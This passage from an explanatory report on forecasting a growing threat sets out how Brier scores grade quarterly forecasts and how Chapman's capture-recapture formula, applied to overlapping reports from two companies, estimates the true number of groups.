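The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better. A 15 percent forecast scores 0.02 if the answer is no and 0.72 if it is yes, while a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. Averaging the scores of all eight quarterly forecasts prevents an analyst from getting a near-perfect score by moving to 99 percent in the last week. Five questions are too few to separate skill from luck, so the written reasons for each change deserve as much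 attention as the score.

### Faster or slower than expected

Based on the starting probabilities, the expected number of questions answered yes by the end of 2028 is about two. If the questions are independent and their chances are spread evenly over the two years, the chance of three or more yes answers by the end of 2027 is only 7 percent, so that outcome would be good evidence that the threat is growing faster than expected. The chance of no yes answers by the end of 2028 is 8 percent, and that outcome would point to slower growth than expected.

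More openness could also produce extra yes answers. The overlap between reports can help to rule this out. Suppose that a year later the two companies in the invented example describe 40 and 50 groups, twice as many as before. If 20 groups appear in both reports, Chapman's formula gives about 99, hardly more than the original 90, and the companies have mostly become better at catching the same groups. If only 10 appear in both, the estimate is about 189, and the number of groups has probably doubled.
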